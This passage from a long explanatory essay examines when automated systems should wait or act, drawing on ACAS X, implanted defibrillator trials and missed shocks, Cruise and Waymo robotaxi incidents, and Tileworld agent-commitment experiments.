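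An engineer can read the 100-foot condition in version 7 and think of an encounter in which it fails, but nobody can check 300 megabytes of numbers that way. A computer can search every entry for unwanted actions, such as a reversal with three seconds left. This search can still miss problems, because the system combines entries according to its uncertainty, and its estimate of where the other aircraft is may be wrong. Simulated flights test the whole system. According to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, from a computing centre in Massachusetts, the developers have run billions of hours of them.

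Adoption has been slow. In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues hoped that a flight test the following year would help make ACAS X the next international standard. Ten years later, Europe still required version 7.1 of TCAS. ACAS X now has separate versions for airliners, helicopters, and large and small drones.

The table also cannot ensure that pilots obey. A better model of disobedience lets the system detect sooner that one crew is going the wrong way, but avoiding a collision then depends on the other crew following an instruction that contradicts the one they received seconds earlier. The 757's captain began to follow the first advisory within about two seconds, which suggests that a reversal could have worked at Überlingen. A crew that had seen several needless reversals might have hesitated, and with 22 seconds left before the collision, each second of delay would have reduced the separation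 by about 50 feet.

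## Implanted defibrillators: randomised trials of waiting longer

Dangerous heart rhythms are common enough in some patients that doctors have compared waiting rules in randomised trials, whereas engineers have to compare them in simulation because collisions between airliners are so rare.

The device in these trials is the *implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* (ICD), a small unit under the skin with a wire running into the heart. It classifies the heart's rhythm beat by beat and decides on its own whether to give an electric shock, which is painful if the patient is conscious.

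Implanted defibrillators (ICDs) treat two rhythms of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In *ventricular tachycardia* (VT), the ventricles beat too fast. The patient may faint or feel almost nothing, and the rhythm may stop by itself within seconds. In *ventricular fibrillation* (VF), the ventricles quiver and pump hardly any blood, so the patient collapses within seconds and usually dies within minutes without a shock. Exercise and disturbances in the heart's upper chambers can also cause a fast pulse, but they rarely require a shock.

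### From a fast beat to a shock

In *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016), who work for the manufacturer, describe the steps in its devices:

1. The ICD measures the interval between each beat and the next, and classifies it as fast or slow by comparing it with a threshold.
2. When 8 of the last 10 intervals are fast, an episode begins and a timer starts.
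3. The timer runs as long as at least 6 of the last 10 intervals are fast. If the number drops below 6, the timer returns to zero and cannot restart until 8 of 10 are fast again.
4. If the latest interval is fast when the time is up, the ICD treats the rhythm, unless further tests suggest that it comes from the upper chambers.

This is an M-of-N rule with hysteresis, because starting an episode takes more fast beats than continuing one. Other manufacturers use a longer count instead of a timer, such as 30 fast intervals out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, 30 beats take 9 seconds.

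The ICD can treat the rhythm with pacing or a shock. *Antitachycardia pacing* is a burst of weak, rapid pulses that can interrupt VT without a shock. To deliver a shock, the device must first charge a capacitor, which takes several seconds. A doctor can program the shock to be *committed*, so that it follows automatically once the capacitor is charged, or *noncommitted*, so that the device first checks whether the fast rhythm is still there. This check is called *reconfirmation*. *A Single Shock During An Episode Of Ventricular Tachycardia* describes a design in which it covers the next five beats.

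Charging does no harm if the shock turns out to be unnecessary, so a noncommitted device can charge early and decide later whether to shock. But if it misreads a few beats at the end, it can cancel a shock that the patient needs.

### MADIT-RIT: higher thresholds and longer delays

Doctors once thought that implanted defibrillators (ICDs) had to react quickly, and at fairly low heart rates, to prevent sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. The MADIT-RIT trial, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2012, tested that belief. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups. All had a high risk of a dangerous arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm) but had not yet had one. Boston Scientific, which made the devices, paid for the trial.

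| Beats per minute | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 to 199 | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Record only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| 200 to 249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

The high-rate group was more a test of a higher threshold than of a longer wait, because its devices waited only 1.5 seconds longer than conventional ones once the heart rate reached 200. The next table shows the percentage of patients with each outcome over an average of 1.4 years. "Inappropriate" treatment means treatment for anything other than a ventricular arrhythmia.

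| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Death from any cause | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The rate of first inappropriate treatments was 79% lower in the high-rate group than with conventional programming (hazard ratio 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34) and 76% lower in the delayed group (0.24, 0.15 to 0.40). The longer waits did not noticeably increase fainting, which affected between 4% and 5% of patients in each group.

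The fall in appropriate treatment is more surprising. The conventional devices had correctly identified real ventricular arrhythmias, but most of these evidently did not need treatment.

### ADVANCE III: about four more seconds

The ADVANCE III trial, published in JAMA in 2013, varied only the length of the count. It randomly assigned 1,902 patients to devices that needed either 18 fast intervals out of 24 or 30 out of 40 before treating. At 200 beats a minute, the longer count adds 3.6 seconds. A quarter of the patients had already had a dangerous arrhythmia, and the median follow-up was 12 months.

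| Events per 100 patient-years | 18 of 24 | 30 of 40 | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All treatments | 67 | 42 | 0.63 (0.51 to 0.78) |
| Antitachycardia pacing | 37 | 23 | 0.58 (0.47 to 0.72) |
| Shocks | 30 | 19 | 0.77 (0.59 to 1.01) |
| First inappropriate shock | 11.6 | 5.1 | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.85) |
| Fainting from an arrhythmia | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.60 (0.76 to 3.41) |
| Death | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.87 (p = 0.50) |

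For every 1,000 patients followed for a year, the longer count avoided about 250 treatments and spared about 65 patients an inappropriate shock. There were also about 12 more faints. That increase could be due to chance, but the confidence interval includes more than three times as many faints, so the trial does not rule out an effect on fainting.

### Why waiting helped

Many fast heart rhythms end by themselves. In *State of the art of ICD programming*, Mastenbroek, Pedersen and colleagues (2014) cite an earlier trial in which 34% of fast ventricular tachycardia episodes stopped while the device was charging, which took a median of 3.3 seconds. They also compare two older trials of patients who had not yet had a dangerous arrhythmia. In those trials, implanted defibrillators (ICDs) treated two to three times as many ventricular arrhythmias as there were sudden cardiac arrests among patients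 without the device, so at least half of the treated arrhythmias would probably not have been fatal.

The longer a fast rhythm continues, the more evidence an ICD also has that it will last. Suppose half of all fast rhythms last until the device treats them, while the other half are brief and have an even chance of ending in any three seconds. A rhythm still going after 3 seconds has a 67% chance of being a lasting one. That rises to 80% after 6 seconds, 89% after 9 and 94% after 12. Every three seconds of waiting avoids half of the remaining needless treatments, so the benefit of waiting keeps shrinking, while the danger to a patient in VF keeps growing.

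Treatment can also do harm. Pacing sometimes sets off a worse arrhythmia, and *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reviews how shocks injure heart muscle. It is less clear how much these harms affect survival. MDedge's *Underlying heart rhythm, not ICD shocks, drives mortality* reports on a study which found that arrhythmias, not shocks, explain why patients who receive shocks die sooner. Patients with the sickest hearts have the most arrhythmias, so they would receive the most shocks even if shocks were harmless.

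### How firm the mortality result is

In MADIT-RIT, 34 patients died in the conventional group, 16 in the high-rate group and 21 in the delayed group. The hazard ratio for death was 0.45 with high-rate programming (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 with delayed programming (0.30 to 1.02). The result for high-rate programming is statistically significant but compatible with a reduction of between 15% and 76%. The interval for delayed programming narrowly includes no effect.

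The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the results "hypothesis generating" and raises the possibility that antitachycardia pacing does harm. If avoiding treatment saved lives in this trial, avoiding pacing would have to explain much of the benefit, because most of the treatments avoided were pacing rather than shocks. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, a later paper by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, still described the cause of the reduction in deaths as incompletely evaluated.

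ADVANCE III found no significant difference in deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) suggests the trials' results may differ because MADIT-RIT used longer delays. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest fall in deaths in MADIT-RIT was in the high-rate group, whose devices hardly waited longer. This group differed from the others in that its devices never treated rhythms below 200 beats a minute.

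*ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (American College of Cardiology, 2017) reports fewer deaths with the longer count among the 545 ADVANCE III patients whose devices had a single wire. This is weak evidence because it comes from one subgroup of a trial that showed no clear benefit overall.

*Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming* states that large trials have definitively shown a substantial reduction in deaths, but these results don't support so strong a claim. The trials show that patients with more restrictive settings receive far fewer needless treatments, and neither trial found more deaths among them. The settings could plausibly save lives too, but the estimate comes mainly from one trial with 71 deaths.

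### A shock cancelled at 22.4 seconds

When MADIT-RIT appeared, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff wrote an editorial, which Stuart quotes in *AHA*, advising doctors to adopt the principle of "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then systematically miss some important arrhythmias.

*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes ten patients whose devices were working normally but did not deliver a needed shock in time. Five died, four survived because someone gave them an external shock, and one survived because the device eventually delivered a shock.

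The first patient was a 66-year-old man with a device from St. Jude Medical. It had already stopped one episode of VF with a single shock. Two months later he collapsed, and the device stored this sequence:

| Seconds into recording | Heart | Device |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | VT at about 153 beats a minute | Takes no action, because its threshold is 190 |
| 6 | The rhythm becomes irregular and then turns into VF | Counts fast intervals |
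| 13.4 | VF | Detects VF, starts pacing and begins to charge |
| 13.4 to 21.8 | VF | Charges, but misses many of the heart's signals |
| 21.2 to 22.1 | VF | Misses three signals in a row and records one long interval of 852 milliseconds |
| 21.8 | VF | Finishes charging |
| 22.4 | VF | Records an interval of 332 milliseconds, classifies the rhythm as normal, cancels the shock and resets its counters to zero |

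The device never detected the VF again. Paramedics restarted the man's heart 13 minutes after he collapsed, but he died of brain damage from lack of oxygen.

The device missed the signals because of a feature that prevents false alarms. After each beat, an ICD briefly becomes less sensitive and then gradually regains sensitivity, so that it does not count the electrical wave of the heart's recovery as another beat. In VF, the signals vary greatly in size, and after one large signal this device was still too insensitive to detect the six smaller ones that followed. When an ICD misses a signal, it records two short intervals as one long one, so a dangerously fast rhythm looks slower.

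The cancellation rule required five slow intervals in a row, not counting any that the device could not classify. If the device had misread one fast interval in five as slow, at random, it would have misread five in a row only once in 3,125 attempts. But one large signal could hide several small ones, so the errors came in clusters, just as one shadow can cause errors in several camera frames.

The last of the five intervals shows how much information the classification discarded. An interval of 852 milliseconds is 70 beats a minute, a normal pulse. An interval of 332 milliseconds is 181 beats a minute, far too fast for a man who has just collapsed. The device counted both equally as evidence of recovery because its threshold was 190 beats a minute, or 315 milliseconds.

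The device classified an interval only if that interval and the average of it and the previous three fell in the same range. With a threshold of 180 beats a minute, or 333 milliseconds, the last interval would have been fast but the average slow, so the device would have left the interval unclassified. Thøgersen and colleagues conclude that the device would have delivered the shock at the next fast beat. A committed shock would also have gone ahead.

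The same kind of rule can cause the opposite error. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a patient whose fast rhythm stopped by itself while the device was charging. The device needed five normal beats to cancel the shock but had classified only four as normal, so it shocked the patient after the heart had recovered. Its lowest threshold, an interval of 500 milliseconds (120 beats a minute), made it harder for a beat to count as normal.

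### Other rules that withheld treatment

An 87-year-old man died after ventricular fibrillation that his device never detected. In its range for slower arrhythmias, the device required 32 consecutive fast intervals, and every interval that appeared slow reset the count to zero. If one interval in ten appears slow, at random, a run of 32 fast intervals takes 281 beats on average, which is more than a minute at 250 beats a minute. A rule requiring 30 fast intervals out of 40 would take about 33 beats, or 8 seconds.

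Another patient's device measured VF as 217 beats a minute because it missed some of the signals. At that rate it applied a regularity test meant to identify irregular rhythms from the upper chambers. VF is irregular too, so the device classified it as harmless and withheld the shock, and the patient died.

In a third case, the device counted some signals twice and wrongly flagged its wire as possibly faulty. As a result, during the patient's cardiac arrest, it raised the number of fast intervals it required from 18 out of 24 to 30 out of 40. The patient survived because he was in hospital and the staff shocked him twice.

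A fourth patient had VT that hovered around his device's threshold of 200 beats a minute. The device recorded a series of brief episodes over 46 minutes but treated none of them, and the man died. It handled each episode as new, just as the Qantas aircraft's computers handled each spike. A threshold of 182 would have led to treatment.

### How often devices fail to treat

At the two hospitals that tracked all deaths among their ICD patients, untreated VF caused 5 of the 47 deaths, even though the devices were set within the recommended range. But Thøgersen and colleagues note that trials of restrictive programming reported no such deaths among 6,414 patients. If the trials missed no such deaths, the true risk over their follow-up was probably below about 1 in 2,100.

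But they may have missed some. Monkhouse and colleagues, in *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, point out that hospitals rarely read a device's memory after a patient dies, and that most tests of detection software use recordings from survivors. In 2020, their London clinic reviewed 849 patients with restrictive settings and found no undetected arrhythmias. The clinic has since found six patients, among its more than 4,000 with ICDs, who died unexpectedly without an appropriate shock. It found them only because their devices happened to transmit data after death.

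*Sudden Unexpected Death in Patients With Implanted Cardiac Defibrillators* (Goldstein, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) examined sudden deaths in MADIT-CRT, an earlier trial with 1,820 patients. According to Monkhouse and colleagues, of the 24 devices that investigators read after a sudden death, four had failed to give a shock and two had triggered the fatal arrhythmia by pacing.

Monkhouse and colleagues also say that between 2019 and 2023, reports of untreated arrhythmias to the US Food and Drug Administration rose faster than the number of implants. This could reflect restrictive settings, or doctors could simply be reporting more cases.

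Newer software is designed to recover some of these misses. One manufacturer's feature checks for signs that the device is missing beats. In a test on recordings from 20,000 ICDs, it would have changed the treatment in 105 episodes, and doctors judged that 86 were real arrhythmias that needed more treatment.

### Current settings

The main international guidance is a 2015 consensus statement that Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2019) revised in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*. For patients who have never had VT, it recommends these settings for the lowest heart rate that the device treats:

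| Manufacturer | Treat from (beats per minute) | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott (formerly St. Jude Medical) | 187 | 30 fast intervals |
| Biotronik | 188 | 30 fast intervals |
| Boston Scientific, option 1 | 185 | 8 of 10 fast intervals, then 12 seconds |
| Boston Scientific, option 2 | 200 | 8 of 10 fast intervals, then 2.5 seconds |
| Medtronic | 188 | 30 of 40 fast intervals |

Thirty intervals at these rates take just under 10 seconds. Several devices use a shorter wait or a different count above about 230 to 250 beats a minute. If doctors know the rate of a patient's ventricular tachycardia, they should set the threshold 10 to 20 beats a minute below it.

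Stiles and colleagues reviewed reports of withheld shocks and revised the settings to reduce the risk. For Medtronic devices that need consecutive fast intervals, they recommend a count of 24. In the example above, where one interval in ten looks slow, reaching that count takes an average of 115 beats instead of 281. They recommend turning off the regularity test in Medtronic devices and in most single-wire Biotronik ones. They also warn that stray beats can reset some Abbott counters, so patients whose devices sense poorly may need a shorter count.

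However, their threshold for Abbott devices would not have saved the first patient. The threshold is 187 beats a minute, or 321 milliseconds between beats, so the device would still have counted an interval of 332 milliseconds as slow.

The update gives randomised trials and large registries more weight than individual cases. Stiles and colleagues argue that a patient who avoids a needless shock never knows it, while a missed arrhythmia leaves a detailed record. Monkhouse and colleagues argue that missed arrhythmias are undercounted, because most devices are never read after the patient dies. Both groups are probably right, which is a reason to read the devices routinely after death, as Monkhouse and colleagues propose. The present settings remain the better choice for most patients, because the trials measured a large benefit and few failures are known.

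### Where a longer wait would work elsewhere

Waiting helps an implanted defibrillator even if its sensing is perfect, because ventricular tachycardia (VT) often stops on its own, and a few more seconds of it usually make treatment no harder. A self-driving car that waits mainly gets a better idea of what is in front of it. A pedestrian may step back, but the car gets closer every second.

The deadline is also much longer than it was for Uber's car. If a patient in VF needs a shock within three minutes, a 12-second wait uses about 7% of the time available. Uber's one-second hold used nearly half of the 2.1 seconds its car needed to stop within its own limits. MADIT-RIT also used shorter waits for more urgent rhythms, from 60 seconds for the slowest treatable rhythms to 2.5 seconds for the fastest. The boundaries in the section on optimal stopping similarly narrow when less time is left. Uber's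 hold was the same length at every speed and distance.

False alarms from an ICD are also harmful. In the conventional group of MADIT-RIT, one patient in five received inappropriate treatment within about a year and a half, so waiting longer could prevent a lot of harm. If an agent's false alarms are rare or mild, the same delay puts people at risk for little gain.

Settings tested in one manufacturer's defibrillators did not always transfer to another's. Trials had tested a threshold of 200 beats a minute only in Boston Scientific devices, which tolerate up to 40% slow intervals and waited less than about 5 seconds at that rate. Some doctors used the same threshold in Medtronic devices, which tolerate only 25% and were set to a longer count. Only one of the ten patients had settings that had passed a trial on his own manufacturer's devices. He received a timely first shock, and his device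 shocked him successfully several times before the signals became too weak for it to detect.

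## San Francisco, 2023, and Austin, 2026: robotaxis that stopped and then moved again

A robotaxi that has already stopped can usually wait with little harm, whereas a defibrillator that waits leaves its patient in danger. The risky step for the robotaxi is moving again. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, stopped for about a twentieth of a second, and then dragged her 6 metres. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote worker gave a wrong answer.

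### A pedestrian thrown into the car's path

The most detailed account of the San Francisco crash is in a filing by Cruise (2024), which contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both and blacked out large parts of the technical analysis.

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the Cruise car was waiting at a red light with nobody in it. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars pulled away. A woman was crossing the road on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

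| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The Cruise software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, travelling at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
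| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software detects that the wheel rotations do not match and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Within a second of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the Cruise software was tracking and classifying her only intermittently. It still braked, because it had detected something in the road ahead and could brake without classifying it.

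Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided touching her only if it had ordered braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that braking deadline. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's route.

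Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) adds that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected.

### Why the car drove off again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending on what the car had hit, how serious the collision seemed, and which side of the car had taken the impact. For this crash, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, while a side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

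The software worked out where the impact was from the object's tracked position just before it. By then the woman was so close that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

The changing label made no difference at this point because the collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, a suitably cautious rule. The critical weakness was in the estimate of the San Francisco pedestrian's position, unlike in Tempe, where a change of label had erased a pedestrian's tracking history.

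A second error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop.

Plenty of other evidence pointed to a person under the car. The software had lost track of a pedestrian a few metres away. Running over her had triggered the anti-lock brakes. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, which the software briefly detected but did not track. Exponent says that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

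The car reached 7.7 mph during the pull-over. It stopped after 6 metres because of the mismatch in its wheel rotations, but the software still had not detected anyone underneath. Koopman notes that it could otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, and one saw that it was already pulling over.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the 950 cars with this software. It says a new version of the collision detection software would have kept the car still in the same crash, but gives no details of what changed. Cruise estimated that the old version could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

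Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5% and 40%, so Cruise was either somewhat unlucky or too optimistic. A larger fleet would encounter the problem more often. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, and at that rate a fault like this one would cause a collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

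California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise had stopped operating by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. The bus also swings out a stop sign.

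In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then set off too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo had already programmed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved on.

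In Atlanta on 22 September, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its stop arm, near students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying still for a school bus took precedence over keeping out of the way. It filed a formal recall in December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

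Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, after an update, and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November cases may have involved cars that had not yet received the final version, but the 1 December case cannot have. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the district described a Waymo car passing a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

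### The wrong answer on 12 January

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

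Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. The worker answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also looking into other violations in Austin, including one that involved a bus on a special-needs route two days later.

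The 12 January incident seems to have had a different cause from the one in the recall. The November update made the cars prioritize staying still when a bus has its signals on. The update cannot help if the software accepts an answer that the signals are off.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall has fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. But the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period afterwards was much longer, so this does not show that the update had no effect. NHTSA has not reached a conclusion.

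Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. Most of the known cases come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, as Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, while Waymo maintains that its cars did better than people.

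### How sure a stopped car should be before it moves

The one-shot rule from the first section also applies to a car that is standing still. Let p be the probability that moving would hurt someone, C_move the harm if it does, and C_wait the cost of staying put a little longer. The car pays C_wait whether or not anyone is in danger, so:

move when p < C_wait / C_move

Suppose that blocking a lane for half a minute does 1 unit of harm and driving over a trapped person does 100,000. (These figures, like the others in this example, are invented.) The car should then move only if the probability that someone is trapped is below 0.001%.

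Suppose a car has just hit something that may be a person, and there is a 10% chance that someone is in front of it or underneath. Its software registers a side impact, and such readings are right 99% of the time. That lowers the probability to 0.11%, which is still about 110 times too high for the car to move. To justify moving on that reading alone, the software would have to mistake a frontal impact for a side impact no more than about once in 11,000 times, and a reading based on one visible leg is far less reliable than that.

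If a car's sensors can barely detect anything underneath it, their failure to detect a person there is weak evidence that nobody is there. The stall warning's silence on Air France 447 was uninformative for the same reason. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user with certainty, including anyone who might be underneath.

The Cruise car also had no deadline for pulling over. Waiting a few more seconds would have had almost no downside and would have brought in a person with a live view of the scene. Koopman therefore recommends waiting briefly for remote help.

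Both cars needed hysteresis with a very wide gap, so that setting off again took far stronger evidence than stopping had.

### What one "No" is worth

The car can use Bayes' rule to combine a remote worker's answer with its own estimate. Suppose the worker is wrong 2% of the time, whether the bus's signals are on or off. A "No" has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. If the car's own sensors put the probability of active signals at 90%, the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:49, so there is still a 16% chance that the signals are on.

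The table gives the probability that the signals are on after a "No", for three assumed error rates.

| Car's own estimate before asking | Worker wrong 10% of the time | Worker wrong 2% of the time | Worker wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 67% | 9% |

If passing a bus with active signals does 1,000 times as much harm, on average, as waiting another minute, the car should go only when the probability that the signals are active is below 0.1%. Even the most favourable case in the table barely meets that threshold. A car that always follows the worker's answer behaves as if the worker were never wrong.

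The Waymo car's uncertainty was high enough to trigger a question, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not give the car's own estimate, so nobody outside the company can say which row applies.

A company can measure its workers' error rate by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. It should use scenes in which its cars actually ask for help, because these are likely to be harder than average. The worker may also make the same mistake as the software for the same reason, such as glare on the lights or a poor camera angle. In that case a "No" is weaker evidence than the error rate suggests, and a second worker looking at the same picture adds little.

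The car should also treat a worker's two possible answers differently, because a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait unnecessarily, while a wrong "No" may send it into the path of a child. One "Yes" is therefore enough to keep the car stopped, but if a "No" contradicts its own sensors, the car should stay stopped and look for better evidence. It could ask someone else a more specific question, such as whether the stop arm is out, or wait until it sees the arm fold in.

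The other drivers in Austin were a poor guide too. Suppose that one driver in 20 passes a bus with active signals, and that almost everyone passes a bus without them. Each passing car then divides the odds of active signals by about 20. If the Waymo car had started with a 90% probability that the signals were active and treated the first three drivers as independent, it would have ended with a 99.9% probability that the signals were off. But drivers are not independent, because they copy each other. According to Shepardson, the passing cars prompted the Waymo car to ask its question. Asking was sensible, but the worker may have seen the same traffic and drawn the same wrong conclusion.

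### When staying put is dangerous

A stopped car can be dangerous if it blocks an ambulance or stands on a railway crossing. Smart Cities Dive reports that people complained about stranded Cruise cars almost from the start of the San Francisco service in 2022, and that the cars were accused of interfering with emergency vehicles. Koopman suspects this criticism was part of the reason the Cruise car pulled over without waiting for advice. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles also addressed the danger of stopped cars.

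The formula accounts for such cases by including the harm from waiting. Suppose a car with passengers has stopped on a railway crossing, and staying there carries a 10% chance of an accident as serious as driving over someone. The car should move if the chance of hurting someone by moving is below 10%. That threshold is 10,000 times as high as the one for blocking a quiet street.

Waiting also does more harm the longer it lasts. A car that blocks a lane for five seconds does almost no harm, but after ten minutes it may be holding up a fire engine. A stopped car can therefore start with a very strict threshold for moving and relax it as the delay becomes more harmful. It should not treat elapsed time as evidence that the way is clear, because someone trapped under the car will still be there after ten minutes.

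A car also needs good evidence that staying put is harmful. Waymo's faulty software left a safe position because it predicted that the car was holding up a bus or another priority vehicle. When that vehicle was the school bus, its flashing lights and extended arm were strong evidence that it was not about to leave. The software could have checked its prediction against these signals before moving the car.

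If a car must move while someone might be underneath, it should creep forward and stop at the first unexpected resistance. The Cruise car took five seconds to stop after its wheel began to slip. At 1 mph, a car that stops within a second of meeting resistance travels less than half a metre further.

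## Software agents: reconsidering plans and knowing when to stop

A stopped robotaxi has to decide when to resume one action. A software agent faces a similar choice before each step of a long plan, when it must decide whether to continue or pause to reconsider the plan. It may never finish if it keeps reconsidering, but if it never does, it will carry on after the reason for the plan has gone.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

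Researchers first measured this trade-off in Tileworld, a simulation that Pollack and Ringuette designed to test how agents should divide their time between thinking and acting (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). The agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and earns points by delivering tiles to holes. Holes appear and disappear during the run, so a hole may vanish before the agent reaches it.

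Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider before every step. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, later made the same comparison on a 20-by-20 grid and found that the better policy depended on how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

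When planning took no time, the bold agent scored higher in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it once the rate of change passed about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. When each plan took four time steps to make, the cautious agent's score fell most. A bold agent needs 14 time steps to reach a hole ten steps away, four to plan and ten to move. A cautious agent plans before every move, so it needs 50, and the hole is much more likely to disappear before it arrives.

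Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, ran a larger experiment in a richer version of Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. It covered 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every rate, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Its advantage was greatest at intermediate rates. In a slow world, an agent has plenty of time to think, so extra thinking does little harm. In a very fast one, an agent completes only a few of the available tasks, and ignoring a good new one hurts its score more.

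Pollack never found that the cautious agent did better, even in fast-changing worlds. This is probably because Pollack's least committed agent stopped work to weigh every change it noticed, which took time, as planning did in the Schut and Wooldridge settings where it was slower. Pollack's committed agents also ignored new options that conflicted with the current plan unless one looked important enough to justify reconsidering. This quick check gives an agent some of the benefits of caution without making it replan at every step.

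### Computing when to reconsider

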